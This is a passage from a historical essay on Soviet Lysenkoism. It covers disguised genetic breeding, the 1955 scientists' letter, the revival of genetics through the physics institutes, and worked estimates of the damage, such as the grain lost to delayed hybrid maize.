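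Somssich thinks the alteration may have saved Rédei from punishment by Hungary's Stalinist government. Rédei fled the country after Soviet tanks crushed the uprising of November 1956. He took a vial of *Arabidopsis* seed to the University of Missouri, where he helped establish this small plant as a standard subject for genetics.

### Breeders who hid their methods

The authorities also received false reports from people who knew that Lysenko was wrong. Pavel Luk'ianenko had told the August session that he worked by Michurinist methods, but he was breeding wheat on ordinary genetic principles at Krasnodar, about 1,200 km from Moscow. He drew many of his parent plants from Vavilov's seed collection. In 1935 his wife and colleague, Polina Luk'ianenko, had crossed an American wheat with an Argentine one that had Japanese dwarf wheat among its ancestors. Dwarf ancestry can give wheat a short,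 strong stalk that carries a heavy ear without falling over.

After nearly two decades of selection, this cross led to the variety Bezostaia-4, which the government approved in 1955. Luk'ianenko crossed it with other wheats to produce Bezostaia-1, which resisted rust and cold and yielded up to 6,000 kg per hectare on the best farms. Lysenko had promised more than twice that yield from branching wheat within two or three years. By 1972 Bezostaia-1 reportedly covered 18 million hectares in the Soviet Union and abroad.

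Luk'ianenko never criticised Lysenko in public. Other geneticists worded their research plans to get past the censors, or added a short Michurinist passage to an otherwise normal paper. The plant institute also continued part of Vavilov's programme, sending out 130 collecting expeditions between 1946 and 1965.

deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, present Luk'ianenko's success as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less complete than historians had believed. This is convincing for practical breeding. A breeder can manage with parent plants, land and patience, and an inspector who watches someone cross two wheats cannot see which theory guided the choice. But a geneticist who mapped genes in fruit flies could not pass the work off as Michurinist.

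The disguise kept valuable plants alive and the skills in use, so younger breeders could learn them at the stations even though the colleges no longer taught them. But it also hid the evidence the government was most likely to notice. Officials who could not follow the argument about genes could still ask which theory had produced the better wheat, and it always seemed to be Lysenko's.

Ivan Benediktov, agriculture minister under both Stalin and Khrushchev, drew this conclusion. In an interview published in 1989, he called Luk'ianenko a devoted student of Lysenko and cited his wheats in Lysenko's defence. Scientists who knew Luk'ianenko insist that he was never Lysenko's student. He had good reason to pretend that he was, but breeders who protected themselves this way also helped protect Lysenko.

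### Cell biology and physiology

The party soon applied the approach of the August session to other fields. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, its ideologists chose a "Lysenko" for each discipline as the only holder of true knowledge, but they cancelled a planned session on physics because nuclear research mattered to the military.

In cell biology, the permitted doctrine came from Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have watched cells form out of living matter that had no cell structure. Since the 1850s biologists had held that every cell comes from the division of an earlier cell. Her claim suited Lysenko because, if cells could form without a parent cell, heredity could not depend on chromosomes passed from cell to cell in an unbroken line. To prove it, she had to show that her material contained no cells or pieces of cells at the start, and other laboratories had to be free to check.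 Instead, at meetings in 1950, the academies glorified her experiments and condemned leading work in the field. They also praised Gevork Bosh'ian, who claimed that viruses turn into bacteria, and bacteria into viruses and antibiotics.

The official doctrine in physiology rested on much better science. Ivan Pavlov, who died in 1936, had shown that a dog learns to salivate at a signal that regularly comes before food, and scientists in many countries accepted his experiments. In October 1949 Stalin wrote to Yuri Zhdanov, who still advised him on science, about how to defeat Pavlov's supposed opponents. He told Zhdanov to gather Pavlov's supporters quietly and give each of them a role before calling a meeting.

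The Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences held this meeting, now known as the Pavlovian session, from 28 June to 4 July 1950. Some of Pavlov's former students accused others of abandoning his teaching. The main target was Leon Orbeli, who had refused to repent in 1948. Speakers also attacked Petr Anokhin, in part for suggesting that Pavlov's theory needed improvement. Both men lost their posts.

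Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* describes the outcome in physiology as less clear-cut than in genetics, because Pavlov's followers could build on sound experiments. But Anokhin's offence was one that any good physiologist would eventually commit, since even a successful theory needs correcting as new results come in. In 1951 a further session imposed the doctrine on psychiatry, requiring psychiatrists to explain mental disorders by excitation and inhibition in the brain and to give up psychological explanations.

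### Lysenkoism outside the Soviet Union

Almost all socialist countries required the teaching of Michurinist biology, using Soviet textbooks or books by local followers of Lysenko. Most Western biologists condemned the August session. Hermann Muller, who had defended genetics in Moscow in 1936, resigned from the Soviet Academy of Sciences, as did the British physiologist Henry Dale. Their protests had little effect in countries allied with the Soviet Union, where the fate of genetics depended mainly on politics.

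In Poland the authorities introduced the doctrine by administrative order, and articles in its favour disappeared from the mass media after 1956, the year the country's leadership changed. Hungarian biologists began to criticise it in 1953, the year the ministry gave Rédei his order. In Romania the doctrine lasted until the mid-1960s.

East Germany largely escaped Lysenkoism. Borinskaya and colleagues name Georg Schneider, who worked with axolotl salamanders, as almost the only researcher there who tried to demonstrate the inheritance of acquired characters. Somssich credits this partly to the geneticist Hans Stubbe and others who resisted Lysenkoism, and partly to the open border in Berlin. Unlike dismissed Soviet geneticists, East German biologists under too much pressure could cross to the West until the wall went up in 1961, so the government had to consider how many it could do without.

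Japan's government did not impose the doctrine, but scientists there discussed it seriously until the mid-1950s. Some on the left saw it as the most advanced biology, and its supposed benefits for farming attracted others. Postwar resentment of the United States, the weakness of Japanese genetics and the lack of clear news about what had happened in Moscow in August 1948 also contributed to the interest. Japanese biologists who lost interest could drop the subject without risking their jobs.

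The Chinese government began persecuting geneticists soon after the August session. It officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956 but before long persecuted geneticists again, this time along with all other scientists.

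## 1952–1966: how the ban was reversed

Stalin, who had made Lysenko's doctrine compulsory, was also the first to permit an attack on it. By 1951 reports of Lysenko's failures had reached him. That year the authorities removed Prezent from all his posts and expelled him from the party. Stalin then allegedly said that "Lysenko should be forced to love criticism", though Borinskaya and colleagues treat the remark as hearsay.

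Turbin's article in *Botanicheskii zhurnal* had a companion piece by a writer named Ivanov. According to Kolar, in *After the Fall of Lyssenko*, Turbin and Ivanov accused Lysenko of usurping a "monopoly" over Soviet genetics, shutting himself off from criticism and keeping young people out of research. The bulletin of the Academy of Sciences soon added a short note that the academy's Institute of Genetics had failed to demonstrate its theories by experiment. The note did not mention Lysenko, but every reader knew that he directed the institute.

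Kolar, writing abroad in 1953, took this as proof that the state had decided to disown Lysenko. He also thought the articles had appeared after Stalin's death, as a gesture by the new leaders, whereas Borinskaya and colleagues date Turbin's to 1952. Kolar was right that nobody could have printed such criticism without permission, but critics were permitted to dispute Lysenko's theory of species, not to defend genes. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, so nobody knows how much further he would have let them go. Khrushchev came to power needing grain as badly as Stalin had, and Lysenko won him over with new promises of higher yields.

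The debate about species continued anyway. In 1954 the party journal *Kommunist* called for free discussion in science and an end to dogmatism in biology, and the Central Committee allowed several biological journals to publish articles on the dispute. Many researchers wrote letters against Lysenko, as did many farm workers who had tried his techniques. The farm workers reported the kind of result that Lysenko's questionnaires of the 1930s had probably missed. But the officials who received their letters were free to ignore them, and did so for two years.

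### The double helix and the letter of 1955

In April 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick, at Cambridge, published the structure of DNA. The molecule has two strands wound around each other, and each is a sequence made from four kinds of chemical unit, abbreviated A, T, G and C. A pairs only with T, and G only with C, so either strand determines the other. For example, the partner of ATGC is TACG. A cell can therefore copy the molecule by separating the strands and building a new partner for each.

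Kol'tsov had proposed in 1927 that cells copy genes from a template, and Prezent had called this idealism. The discovery of the double helix revealed the template's chemical structure. This was very hard to reconcile with Lysenko's teaching that no special substance carries heredity, though it did not by itself disprove the inheritance of acquired characters. Physicists and chemists could follow the argument against Lysenko even if they knew nothing about wheat.

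Some physicists and mathematicians were already learning biology privately. Ichikawa's *Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony*, citing the historian Slava Gerovitch, describes how the mathematician Aleksei Liapunov started a study circle at home for his two daughters, who wanted to become biologists. He invited geneticists, including Dubinin, to speak, and gradually became convinced that ending Lysenko's dominance was the most important problem in Soviet science.

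In October 1955 a large group of scientists sent the party leadership a letter asking it to end the ban. Aleksandrov, the cell biologist whose memoir describes Lysenko's methods, wrote the letter with the botanist D. V. Lebedev and the geneticist Yu. M. Olenov, and the three collected the signatures. Ichikawa counts 297 signatures, while Borinskaya and colleagues say more than 300. The signatories included the physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitalii Ginzburg, who all later won Nobel prizes, and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes such as Iulii Khariton, Iakov Zel'dovich and Mstislav Keldysh.

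Zhebrak had warned the Central Committee ten years earlier that Lysenko was embarrassing the country abroad, and had been tried by a court of honour. The new letter came from people the government needed for its weapons. Khrushchev was also reducing censorship and repression, so signing was less dangerous than defending genetics had been in 1948. He reportedly called the letter outrageous, but in 1956 Lysenko gave up the presidency of VASKhNIL.

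*Академик Трофим Лысенко* (Academician Trofim Lysenko, 2023), an admiring article in the journal of Moscow's Kutafin law university, says instead that Lysenko lost the post for opposing Khrushchev's campaign to plough up the virgin steppe, which he expected to cause erosion. The article cites no document for this. A quarrel over the steppe may have made Khrushchev readier to let him go, but the letter's signatories had asked for an end to his control of biology only months before, and Borinskaya and colleagues treat the resignation as a concession to them. The concession was limited, since Lysenko stayed on as Khrushchev's personal adviser on agriculture and kept the Institute of Genetics.

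### Genetics in the physics institutes

The physicists had a practical reason to want geneticists back. Hermann Muller had shown in the 1920s that X-rays cause mutations, and radiation from a nuclear explosion does the same. If the radiation alters a gene in an egg or sperm cell, a child can inherit the damage. The Soviet government was testing hydrogen bombs and needed to know how many mutations a given dose would cause. Lysenko's followers could not estimate this because they denied that genes existed.

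The matter became urgent after the American test at Bikini in 1954 made fallout an international issue. In July 1955 the Academy of Sciences held a conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Leon Orbeli, the physiologist who had refused to repent in 1948, organised its biology section and told the participants that atomic energy affects living bodies whatever its purpose. In June 1956 the academy's Presidium decided to set up a radiation genetics laboratory in its Institute of Biophysics, and Dubinin became the laboratory's head.

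Four months later the academy was due to re-elect its president, the chemist Aleksandr Nesmeianov, who was the only candidate. Tamm, Petr Kapitsa and three other leading physicists proposed postponing the election, because Dubinin still had no institute and Nesmeianov had no plan for radical change in biology. The Presidium refused. But the mood had changed a good deal by 29 March 1957, when the Presidium discussed a large new centre for radiation biology. According to the minutes, which Ichikawa found, Kapitsa told his colleagues that biologists, and no longer physicists, would decide the next war, and that "we have been timidly left behind here."

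The academy founded the centre within a month, with help from the atomic industry's directorate, and the biochemist Vladimir Engel'gardt led it. The Institute of Chemical Physics, under the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov, invited Joseph Rapoport to head a department. Rapoport was the only one of the eight defenders of genetics in 1948 who had never recanted. Dismissed geneticists again had employers who did not answer to Lysenko, as Chailakhyan had in the 1930s.

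Engel'gardt's centre was still barely functioning more than a year after it was founded. He complained that the laboratory of radiation genetics had intolerable premises, and that health inspectors repeatedly stopped work with isotopes in the academy's biological institutes because the institutes had no suitable rooms.

The largest refuge was in Siberia. In June 1957 the Presidium approved an Institute of Cytology and Genetics at Novosibirsk, made Dubinin its director and let him choose his own staff and subjects. At the beginning of 1958 it had 101 staff and 400 square metres of space. Science First Hand's *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia* describes a department working in three rooms.

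By December 1958 the institute's plan listed 23 laboratories, only two with radiation in their names. Others dealt with cancer, viruses, farm animals and hybrid vigour, which Soviet maize growers had gone without under Lysenko. The need to study radiation had given Dubinin the means to rebuild most of genetics. Science First Hand says that by the mid-1950s the country had no genetics left to salvage and could only revive it. This is a little too bleak, since breeders such as Luk'ianenko had kept some of the skills in use, but it fits genetics teaching and much of the laboratory research.

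### Khrushchev's renewed support

Dubinin got his institute just as Lysenko was returning to favour. Khrushchev made his support for Lysenko clear again in 1957. Farms were in crisis, and Lysenko's cheap methods for raising yields attracted him. On 19 April Lysenko wrote to Nesmeianov that outsiders were running the research on radiation and heredity, although his own institute already did this work on Michurinist principles. He said Nesmeianov should remove the "fictitious leaders". In October Lysenko's institute held a conference for 375 people, where his deputy Nuzhdin declared that the chromosome theory contradicted materialism.

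A year later the mathematician Sergei Sobolev answered this kind of argument in public. He had been a deputy to Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic bomb project. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (Kutateladze, 2008) describes the report that Sobolev and Liapunov prepared for a national conference on the philosophy of science in October 1958. They defended genetics and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms, and wrote that no scientist would propose directed evolution without selection. Sobolev told the audience that facts are neither materialist nor idealist, and that nobody could call one atomic bomb idealist and another materialist. The organisers printed the proceedings in a large edition.

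In January 1959 the Central Committee sent a commission of Lysenko's supporters to Novosibirsk. Ichikawa found the record of their meeting with the leaders of the academy's Siberian branch. Mikhail Ol'shanskii, who would soon become minister of agriculture, objected that the institute followed only one direction in biology. He said it was improper to entrust the science to a single approach, although his own side had made a single approach compulsory in 1948.

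Mikhail Lavrent'ev, the mathematician who headed the Siberian branch, replied that he had no room for more people. When Ol'shanskii called the institute's work "methodologically incorrect", Lavrent'ev asked whether it was incorrect to raise the sugar yield of beets. Ol'shanskii eventually conceded that he did not reject any method that brought benefits. Another member of the commission, A. G. Utekhin, demanded quicker results for farming, and Dubinin thanked him for not wanting to close the institute.

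That August I. S. Sizov, a professor at Vavilov's old plant institute, asked *Pravda* why the country needed a second genetics institute. Lavrent'ev answered that the academy had followed the correct procedure, and did not discuss heredity. Ichikawa thinks the second institute survived partly because it belonged to the Siberian branch, which had considerable independence from the Presidium in Moscow, and because the Presidium had some independence from the party.

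These arrangements could protect the institute better than they could protect its director. In a 1959 speech to the Central Committee, Khrushchev praised Lysenko, belittled Dubinin's work and rebuked the Siberian branch for appointing him. Kutateladze dates the speech to 29 June and Ichikawa to 29 July. Dubinin lost the directorship, but the laboratories stayed open and the institute kept growing.

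Genetics also gradually returned to teaching. Between 1953 and 1955 two of its supporters ran the biology faculty at Leningrad State University and brought back staff dismissed after the August session. Mikhail Navashin began lecturing on genetics there in 1955. His successor, Mikhail Lobashev, published a genetics textbook in 1963, the first in fifteen years. Lysenko, who thought Mendel's ratios meaningless, had returned to the presidency of VASKhNIL in 1961. He did not hold it for long, but Khrushchev was still taking his advice while Lobashev taught those ratios to students in Leningrad.

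### October 1964 and the farm at Gorki Leninskie

The Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964 for reasons that went well beyond biology. The case against Lysenko's theory was no stronger than before, but he had lost his protector. Within months newspapers were printing criticism of Lysenko and explanations of genetics. In 1965 he lost the directorship of the Institute of Genetics, which he had held since Vavilov's arrest, and in 1966 the academy created an Institute of General Genetics under Dubinin.

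Lysenko's last important claim to practical success was a herd of dairy cows at his experimental farm, Gorki Leninskie. Aleksandrov lists a method for breeding cattle with high-fat milk among Lysenko's recipes. According to *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, Lysenko kept an experimental farm after his fall and reportedly fed the cows butter and chocolate, hoping to create a breed that would always give rich milk. In 1965 a commission from the Academy of Sciences inspected Gorki Leninskie and ruled against Lysenko.

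A herd with rich milk is easy to mistake for evidence that acquired characters are inherited. The fat content of milk varies between breeds and between cows of the same breed. A farm that brings in bulls from a high-fat breed and sells the cows with low-fat milk will raise its average, as classical genetics predicts. Generous feeding can also improve the output of the cows that receive it without changing what they pass on. To find out whether feeding had altered heredity, inspectors would have to compare the daughters of well-fed and ordinarily fed parents of the same breeding, keep all the daughters on the same diet, and count every cow, including those the farm had sold.

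The percentage of fat is also a poor measure of a dairy cow. Suppose, with invented figures, that one cow gives 6,000 kg of milk a year at 3.5% fat and another gives 4,000 kg at 5%. Their yearly butterfat is

6,000 × 0.035 = 210 kg and 4,000 × 0.05 = 200 kg.

The second cow's milk is much richer, but she produces a third less of it and less butterfat in total. A farm that advertised only the butterfat percentage could present this loss as an improvement, much as Lysenko had once cited the size of a wheat ear instead of the yield of a field.

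Such a check required no new techniques in 1965. Breeders could have made it at any time in the previous ten years if someone had been able to order it without offending Khrushchev.

### Posts and silence after 1964

The change of leader restored genetics but did not remove Lysenko's supporters. They continued to run VASKhNIL, along with departments and faculties in the agricultural colleges and even several universities, where they trained new followers. Pavel Lobanov, the deputy minister who had chaired the August session, was president of VASKhNIL from 1965 to 1978. Lysenko himself still had an office at the Academy of Sciences in 1971. The American historian Loren Graham recalls leaving drafts of some articles there that year in the hope of an interview (Graham 2018).

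Even after geneticists were allowed to work again, historians could not freely explain why genetics had been banned. Zhores Medvedev wrote most of his history of the affair while Lysenko was still in power, and it circulated in typescript because no Soviet publisher could print it. After the English translation came out, the authorities confined him in a psychiatric hospital, and later expelled him while he was on a research visit to London. Harper writes that others who tried to record the events, including Mark Popovsky, Valery Soyfer and Raissa Berg, were treated similarly.

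Borinskaya and colleagues say that a tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, and Harper dates the end of restrictions on the history of human genetics to about 1990. *Pravda* printed the 1955 letter in January 1989, more than 33 years after the scientists sent it. On 16 October 1990, according to Scientific Russia, a group of geneticists became Heroes of Socialist Labour, a title Lysenko had received in 1945.

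The silence suited officials, since an open account of 1948 would have raised the question of who had approved it. But it left a generation of students in Lysenkoist departments without a public explanation of what was wrong with the doctrine. Borinskaya and colleagues observe that the recent writers who defend Lysenko all studied from Lysenkoist textbooks and began their careers in institutes his followers controlled.

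### The attempts to rehabilitate Lysenko

Two books published in 2014 brought the revival to wide attention. Petr Kononkov, a vegetable breeder and former student of Lysenko, took the title of his book, *Two Worlds, Two Ideologies*, from a section of the 1948 speech. He credited Lysenko with saving the country from famine and called geneticists national traitors. Russia's Ministry of Culture supported the publication. In *The Unknown Lysenko*, Zhivotovsky, a biostatistician at the institute of general genetics, presented Lysenko as a founder of the study of plant development in Russia.

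Zhivotovsky also writes that geneticists of the 1920s and early 1930s believed genes predetermined every trait and the environment only supplied food. This caricatures their views. Muller had used X-rays, an outside influence, to change genes, and Vavilov told the 1939 meeting that a plant as it grows differs from its hereditary make-up.

In 2015 the entomologist Anatolii Shatalkin called the August session destructive, but blamed party ideologists, Anglo-American scientists and the US State Department for setting the two sides against each other. In 2023 the Kutafin law journal reprinted part of Lysenko's 1948 report under the heading "scientific heritage". The introduction to the reprint acknowledges that genetics has disproved his theory, but claims that he achieved impressive practical successes with it. One of its examples is vernalization, for which Konstantinov had found a gain of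 about half a percent.

Kolchinsky and three colleagues described the trend in a 2017 article, "Russia's new Lysenkoism". Observational Epidemiology's *While on the subject of Lysenko* (2021) quotes their summary of Graham's explanation, which combines the popularity of epigenetics, the growing influence of the Orthodox Church and sympathy for Stalin. They themselves consider the movement largely political. Open Access Government's *Mendel Darwin and Lysenko the battle toward understanding genetics* (2022) quotes their finding that its supporters accuse genetics of "serving the interests of American imperialism". Most Russian biologists reject the movement, and geneticists and historians wrote many critical reviews of the 2014 books.

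Lysenko's defenders cite epigenetics to argue that he was ahead of his time, and their argument deserves an answer on its merits. Epigenetics is the study of lasting changes in gene activity that don't alter the DNA sequence, such as those that cold causes in winter wheat. Some of these changes pass to offspring, particularly in plants.

But these changes work by switching genes on and off, and Lysenko denied that genes exist. His best-known example also fails, because the effect of cold on wheat does not last into the next generation. As for the broader claim that plants pass on useful adjustments to their surroundings, *The social construction of the social epigenome and the larger biological context* finds no evidence that epigenetically inherited traits in plants are adaptive. The cold-tolerant rice is a more recent exception, though selection helped produce it.

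Geneticists discovered much of this with the methods Lysenko wanted to ban. *Population epigenetics* recounts that in 1956, the year Lysenko resigned from VASKhNIL, the Canadian geneticist Alexander Brink described paramutation in maize, in which one version of a gene causes a heritable change in the activity of another version in the same plant. Brink could recognise it because he saw that the offspring departed from the proportions Mendel's rules predicted. A biologist who regarded those proportions as meaningless would have had no reason to find the result surprising.

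## What the suppression of genetics cost

Estimates of Lysenkoism's harm range from a few hundred ruined careers to millions of deaths from hunger. They differ so much partly because writers combine different kinds of loss. A geneticist shot in 1937, a lecturer demoted in 1948 and a maize harvest that could have been larger in 1955 need separate evidence, and Lysenko's share of the blame differs for each.

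### People killed, imprisoned and dismissed

Borinskaya and colleagues collect the counts that refer to particular institutions or periods.

| Loss | Number |
|---|---|
| VASKhNIL academicians shot, 1936–38 | 12 of 52 |
| Leading researchers at Vavilov's plant institute who were shot or died in prison | at least 10 |
| Plant institute researchers who survived long prison terms or exile | 12 |
| Plant institute researchers dismissed after Vavilov's arrest | more than 26 |
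| College teachers dismissed, autumn 1948 | 127, including 66 professors |
| People dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership after the August session | several thousand |

The 127 teachers are among the several thousand, so these numbers can't be added. The exact number of geneticists and agronomists shot in the Great Purge is unknown, but the plant institute alone lost at least 48 people. For comparison, Borinskaya and colleagues cite a count of 41 biologists persecuted in Nazi Germany, of whom the regime murdered two and dismissed 39 for political or racial reasons.

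Popular accounts often say that more than 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or their freedom in the campaign against genetics, usually citing Valery Soyfer or Vadim Birstein's *The Perversion of Knowledge*. The closest of the counts above is Strunnikov's "several thousand", which covers people who lost a post or a rank after August 1948. It therefore includes department heads demoted to ordinary researchers but leaves out everyone shot in the 1930s. So 3,000 is a reasonable round number for damaged careers, but far too high for imprisonments after the August 1948 session. According to Glazko and Cheshko (2013), in *Август–48. Феномен «пролетарской науки»* (August 1948: The Phenomenon of "Proletarian Science"), the authorities arrested only one scientist, the geneticist Vladimir Efroimson, directly for opposing Lysenko.

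Some of those who lost their posts stayed in science. On 26 August, the academy's Presidium issued a decree, *Michurinist Biology* (1948), that abolished Dubinin's laboratory of cytogenetics. Ten days earlier, the Central Committee had said that members of his staff who could rebuild their work on Michurinist lines should move to other institutes, which meant they could keep a salary if they gave up their subject.

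Counts of dismissals omit some losses. The mycologist Konstantin Murashinskii, in Omsk, refused to accept the results of the August session and killed himself after he was accused of fascism. Aleksandr Promptov, a founder of Soviet research on animal behaviour, and Dmitrii Sabinin, one of the four biologists who had answered Lysenko in print in 1947, also killed themselves. Sabinin had lost his university post and hoped to publish his book on plant physiology, but in the spring of 1951 the printers broke up the finished type. More than 70 professors lost their posts for protesting against Olga Lepeshinskaia's claim that cells form from non-cellular living matter. Beresten and Sukhomlyn (2026) found that party bodies had begun closing centres of genetics research in 1947, so a count that starts with the August session misses earlier losses.

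The effects varied from place to place. In Tomsk, in Siberia, more than 50 people lost their positions. Lithuanian scientists recalled a mild campaign, in which the leaders of their academy criticised colleagues as a formality and some researchers slightly changed their topics. But Blažytė-Baužienė (2010), in *Lysenkizmas ir Lietuva* (Lysenkoism and Lithuania), points out that Lithuania was going through arrests, mass deportations and forced collectivization in the same years. Changing a thesis topic may have seemed minor by comparison.

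### Research and teaching

The ban lasted sixteen years, but it interrupted some biologists' work for less time and others' for much longer. A geneticist who joined Dubinin's radiation laboratory in 1956 had lost eight years. Students waited longer for a new genetics textbook, since none appeared between 1938 and the early 1960s (Young, 1978, *Getting Started on Lysenkoism*).

The damage probably lasted longest in medicine. Young, a historian of science who visited the Soviet Union in 1971, writes that generations of medical students learned no genetics. A student who entered medical school at 18 in 1948 would have turned 60 in 1990, so the country had doctors without this training long after the ban ended. Lysenko did not cause all of this, since the authorities had closed Levit's institute in 1937, largely over eugenics.

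Molecular biology began abroad during the ban. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA appeared in Russian in an obscure volume on the chemistry of nucleotides, which sold out immediately, but teachers of the genetics that made the paper important were harder to find. Young met biologists who had moved into the history of science to escape Lysenkoism, and heard about one who had failed his examinations because he could not memorise Lysenko's doctrine.

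The campaign against genetics also drove much of the statistics out of biology and medicine. Glazko and Cheshko write that statistics came under attack after 1948 as a tool of genetics, and that researchers learned that using it could get them labelled Mendelists. Yet in February 1949 Sergei Kaftanov, the minister who had ordered the purge of the colleges, introduced a 50-hour course in mathematical statistics for engineering students. A doctor comparing two treatments therefore had reason to avoid the same calculation that engineering students could learn for telling whether a difference was due to chance. The avoidance of statistics may have done as much damage as the loss of genetics itself, because it weakened experiments on subjects that had nothing to do with heredity.

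The suppression also harmed science in other countries. Soviet researchers had discovered that chemicals can cause mutations and had worked out a genetic method of controlling insect pests. Western scientists had no access to this work and had to rediscover both.

The overall setback to Soviet biology is harder to estimate. A short Linda Hall Library biography of Lysenko repeats a common saying that he and Stalin set Soviet agricultural science back 50 years, but gives no basis for the number. The British evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith wrote in a *London Review of Books* essay, *The Dialectical Biologist*, that Russian biology had still not recovered thirty years later. He was well placed to judge, but this is only his impression. A historian could measure the lag by counting papers and careers in Soviet genetics before and after 1948 and comparing them with Soviet chemistry and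 with genetics abroad. Plant breeding offers something closer to a measurement, because records show when farms adopted new varieties.

### Money wasted on trees and seed

Young cites an estimate that planting trees in clusters wasted one billion roubles. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is in old or new roubles, since the government exchanged ten old roubles for one new one in 1961. It probably overstates the cost of Lysenko's advice, because many of the trees would have died in well-spaced rows too.

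Vernalization used up grain, because farms had to sow twice as much seed. Suppose that each of the 14 million hectares that Burda reports for 1940 took an extra 100 kg of seed and gave back only the extra 4 kg of grain that Konstantinov had found. The yearly loss would be

14 million × (100 − 4) kg ≈ 1.3 million tonnes.

This figure is closer to a maximum than a best guess. Farms had reason to exaggerate the area they treated, some probably did not double their seed, and Konstantinov may already have subtracted the extra seed from his result.

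Khrushchev's campaign to plough the virgin steppe was much larger, and its failures were among the charges against him in 1964. Young writes that Lysenko backed the plan with a scientific memorandum, whereas Lysenko's admirers say he lost the presidency of VASKhNIL for opposing it. Unless that disagreement is settled, Lysenko should not be blamed for the losses on the steppe.

### Whether wheat yields show any harm

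In their 1976 essay "The Problem of Lysenkoism", the American evolutionary biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin challenged the assumption that Lysenko ruined Soviet farming. Both were Marxists, but they did not defend his biology. They examined statistics on wheat yields and found no sign that he had harmed the country's most important crop.

Crop yields are a useful check on stories of widespread crop failure. If Lysenko's methods had ruined wheat on a large scale, yields should have dropped when farms adopted them and recovered when farms gave them up. But the absence of a drop is weak evidence that nothing was lost, because other causes affected Soviet yields far more than any breeder could.

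The largest of these was the war. Glazko and Cheshko report that the average grain yield in 1946 was only 53% of the 1940 level. A return to the 1940 level would therefore have been a rise of

1 / 0.53 − 1 ≈ 89%,

without any improvement on prewar farming. Yields were bound to rise during the first years of the ban, whatever biologists were allowed to teach.

We also cannot tell from rising yields how high they would have been with genetics. Economists in the 1920s expected grain yields to grow by 16–18 kg per hectare a year, from about 800 kg in 1928 to 1,030–1,050 kg in 1942. Collectivization ended that growth. Yields fell by about 3% a year across the country, then rose by only a fraction of a percent a year from 1933 to 1940. In the late 1940s ordinary wheat still yielded 700–800 kg. This was roughly a quarter below the forecast, but collectivization and the war can explain the shortfall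 even if Lysenko had no effect on yields.

Comparison with other countries has the opposite weakness, because it can overstate the damage Lysenko did. American wheat yields had hardly changed for half a century before new breeding methods arrived, and by the early 1950s they were a third higher. Mexican yields tripled between 1950 and 1970. But the new varieties needed a lot of fertiliser. American farmers raised their use of nitrogen sixteenfold in the 25 years after the war, and Soviet farms could not have matched that even if genetics had not been suppressed. Part of the gap in yields was therefore due to a shortage of fertiliser.

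Wheat was also the crop least likely to show the effects of the ban on genetics. It pollinates itself, so a breeder can cross two plants, select among their descendants and obtain a variety that farmers can multiply without further crossing. Luk'ianenko did this for years while claiming to follow Michurin. Levins and Lewontin's statistics therefore include wheat bred by geneticists posing as Michurinists.

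The age of the varieties on farms is a more sensitive measure. Breeders keep producing wheats that yield more or resist the latest strains of disease, but a country benefits only when farmers replace the old ones. The most widely grown American wheats were on average 16–18 years old in 1910 and 4–6 years old by about 1960. Glazko and Cheshko found that over the same period the leading Soviet spring wheats tended to get older, by about five or six years each decade. Yield statistics alone would not have revealed this slowdown in replacement. Poor seed production and the indifference of collective farms probably contributed to it, so the ban was not the only cause.

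### The grain lost by delaying hybrid maize

Maize allows a better estimate of the cost, because breeders need the theory of inbreeding to produce the best hybrids and officials recorded when they rejected and accepted those hybrids.

Soviet breeders had not been far behind the Americans. They resumed inbreeding maize at Dnepropetrovsk in 1924–25, and in the 1930s they crossed the inbred lines to make hybrids of the American type. At a conference on maize in October 1935, Ivan Kozhukhov of the plant institute explained that a hybrid's extra vigour fades after the first generation. Lysenko replied that crosses between ordinary varieties could keep it for generations, which would spare farms from making new seed every year. Even so, in March 1939 the agriculture commissariat ordered a station at Krasnodar to multiply the parent lines of two of the Dnepropetrovsk hybrids.

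Hybrid maize had a second chance after the war, when the Central Committee endorsed it in February 1947 and breeders imported inbred lines from the United States. But in 1949, after the August 1948 session, a conference in Odessa ruled in favour of crosses between varieties and let farms sow second- and third-generation seed, which saved money on seed but lost much of the benefit. Between 1950 and 1954 the area devoted to producing hybrid seed fell by more than half, and in 1955 hybrids covered less than 1% of Soviet maize land. On 1 March 1956 the party and government ordered farms to switch to hybrids of inbred lines, which covered about half of the country's maize land by the mid-1960s.

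That put the Soviet Union 20–23 years behind the United States. Glazko and Cheshko trace the start of this lag to the First World War and the Civil War, which destroyed the earliest Russian breeding material. But latecomers usually catch up. American states that began work around 1917 took an average of 15.5 years to get from inbred lines to marketed hybrids, while those that began around 1935 took 4.3. The Soviet lag stayed the same until the end of the 1960s, and Lysenko's opposition is a large part of the reason.

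Suppose that without him hybrids would have spread at the same pace, only *T* years sooner, and that each hectare of hybrids yields *G* kg more per year than ordinary maize. Each hectare that eventually grew hybrids then lost

*L* = *T* × *G*.

For a low estimate, *T* is the seven years from the Odessa conference to the order of 1956. For a high estimate it is 23 years, the whole lag behind the United States. The high value of *G* is 400 kg, the gain implied by the American figures that Vavilov quoted in 1939. The low value is half of it, on the assumption that poorly equipped Soviet farms would have gained less. The results are

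7 × 200 = 1,400 kg and 23 × 400 = 9,200 kg.

Over its full length, the delay in adopting hybrid maize lost the country between 1.4 and 9.2 million tonnes of grain for every million hectares that later switched to hybrids. Per hectare, that equals about two to twelve ordinary Soviet wheat harvests of the late 1940s.

The true figure is probably closer to the low one. The high one includes the effects of two wars that began before Lysenko had finished his education and of the war that Germany started in 1941. The government also struggled to introduce hybrids even when it wanted them. It planned to finish the switch in two or three years but was only halfway through after nearly ten. Glazko and Cheshko credit hybrids with about 20% of the rise in Soviet maize yields while hybrids were spreading, compared with 35–40% in the United States. The calculation also leaves out crosses between varieties,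 which had some value. If Soviet farms would have wasted most of the benefit anyway, even 1,400 kg is too high.

### The Soviet famines

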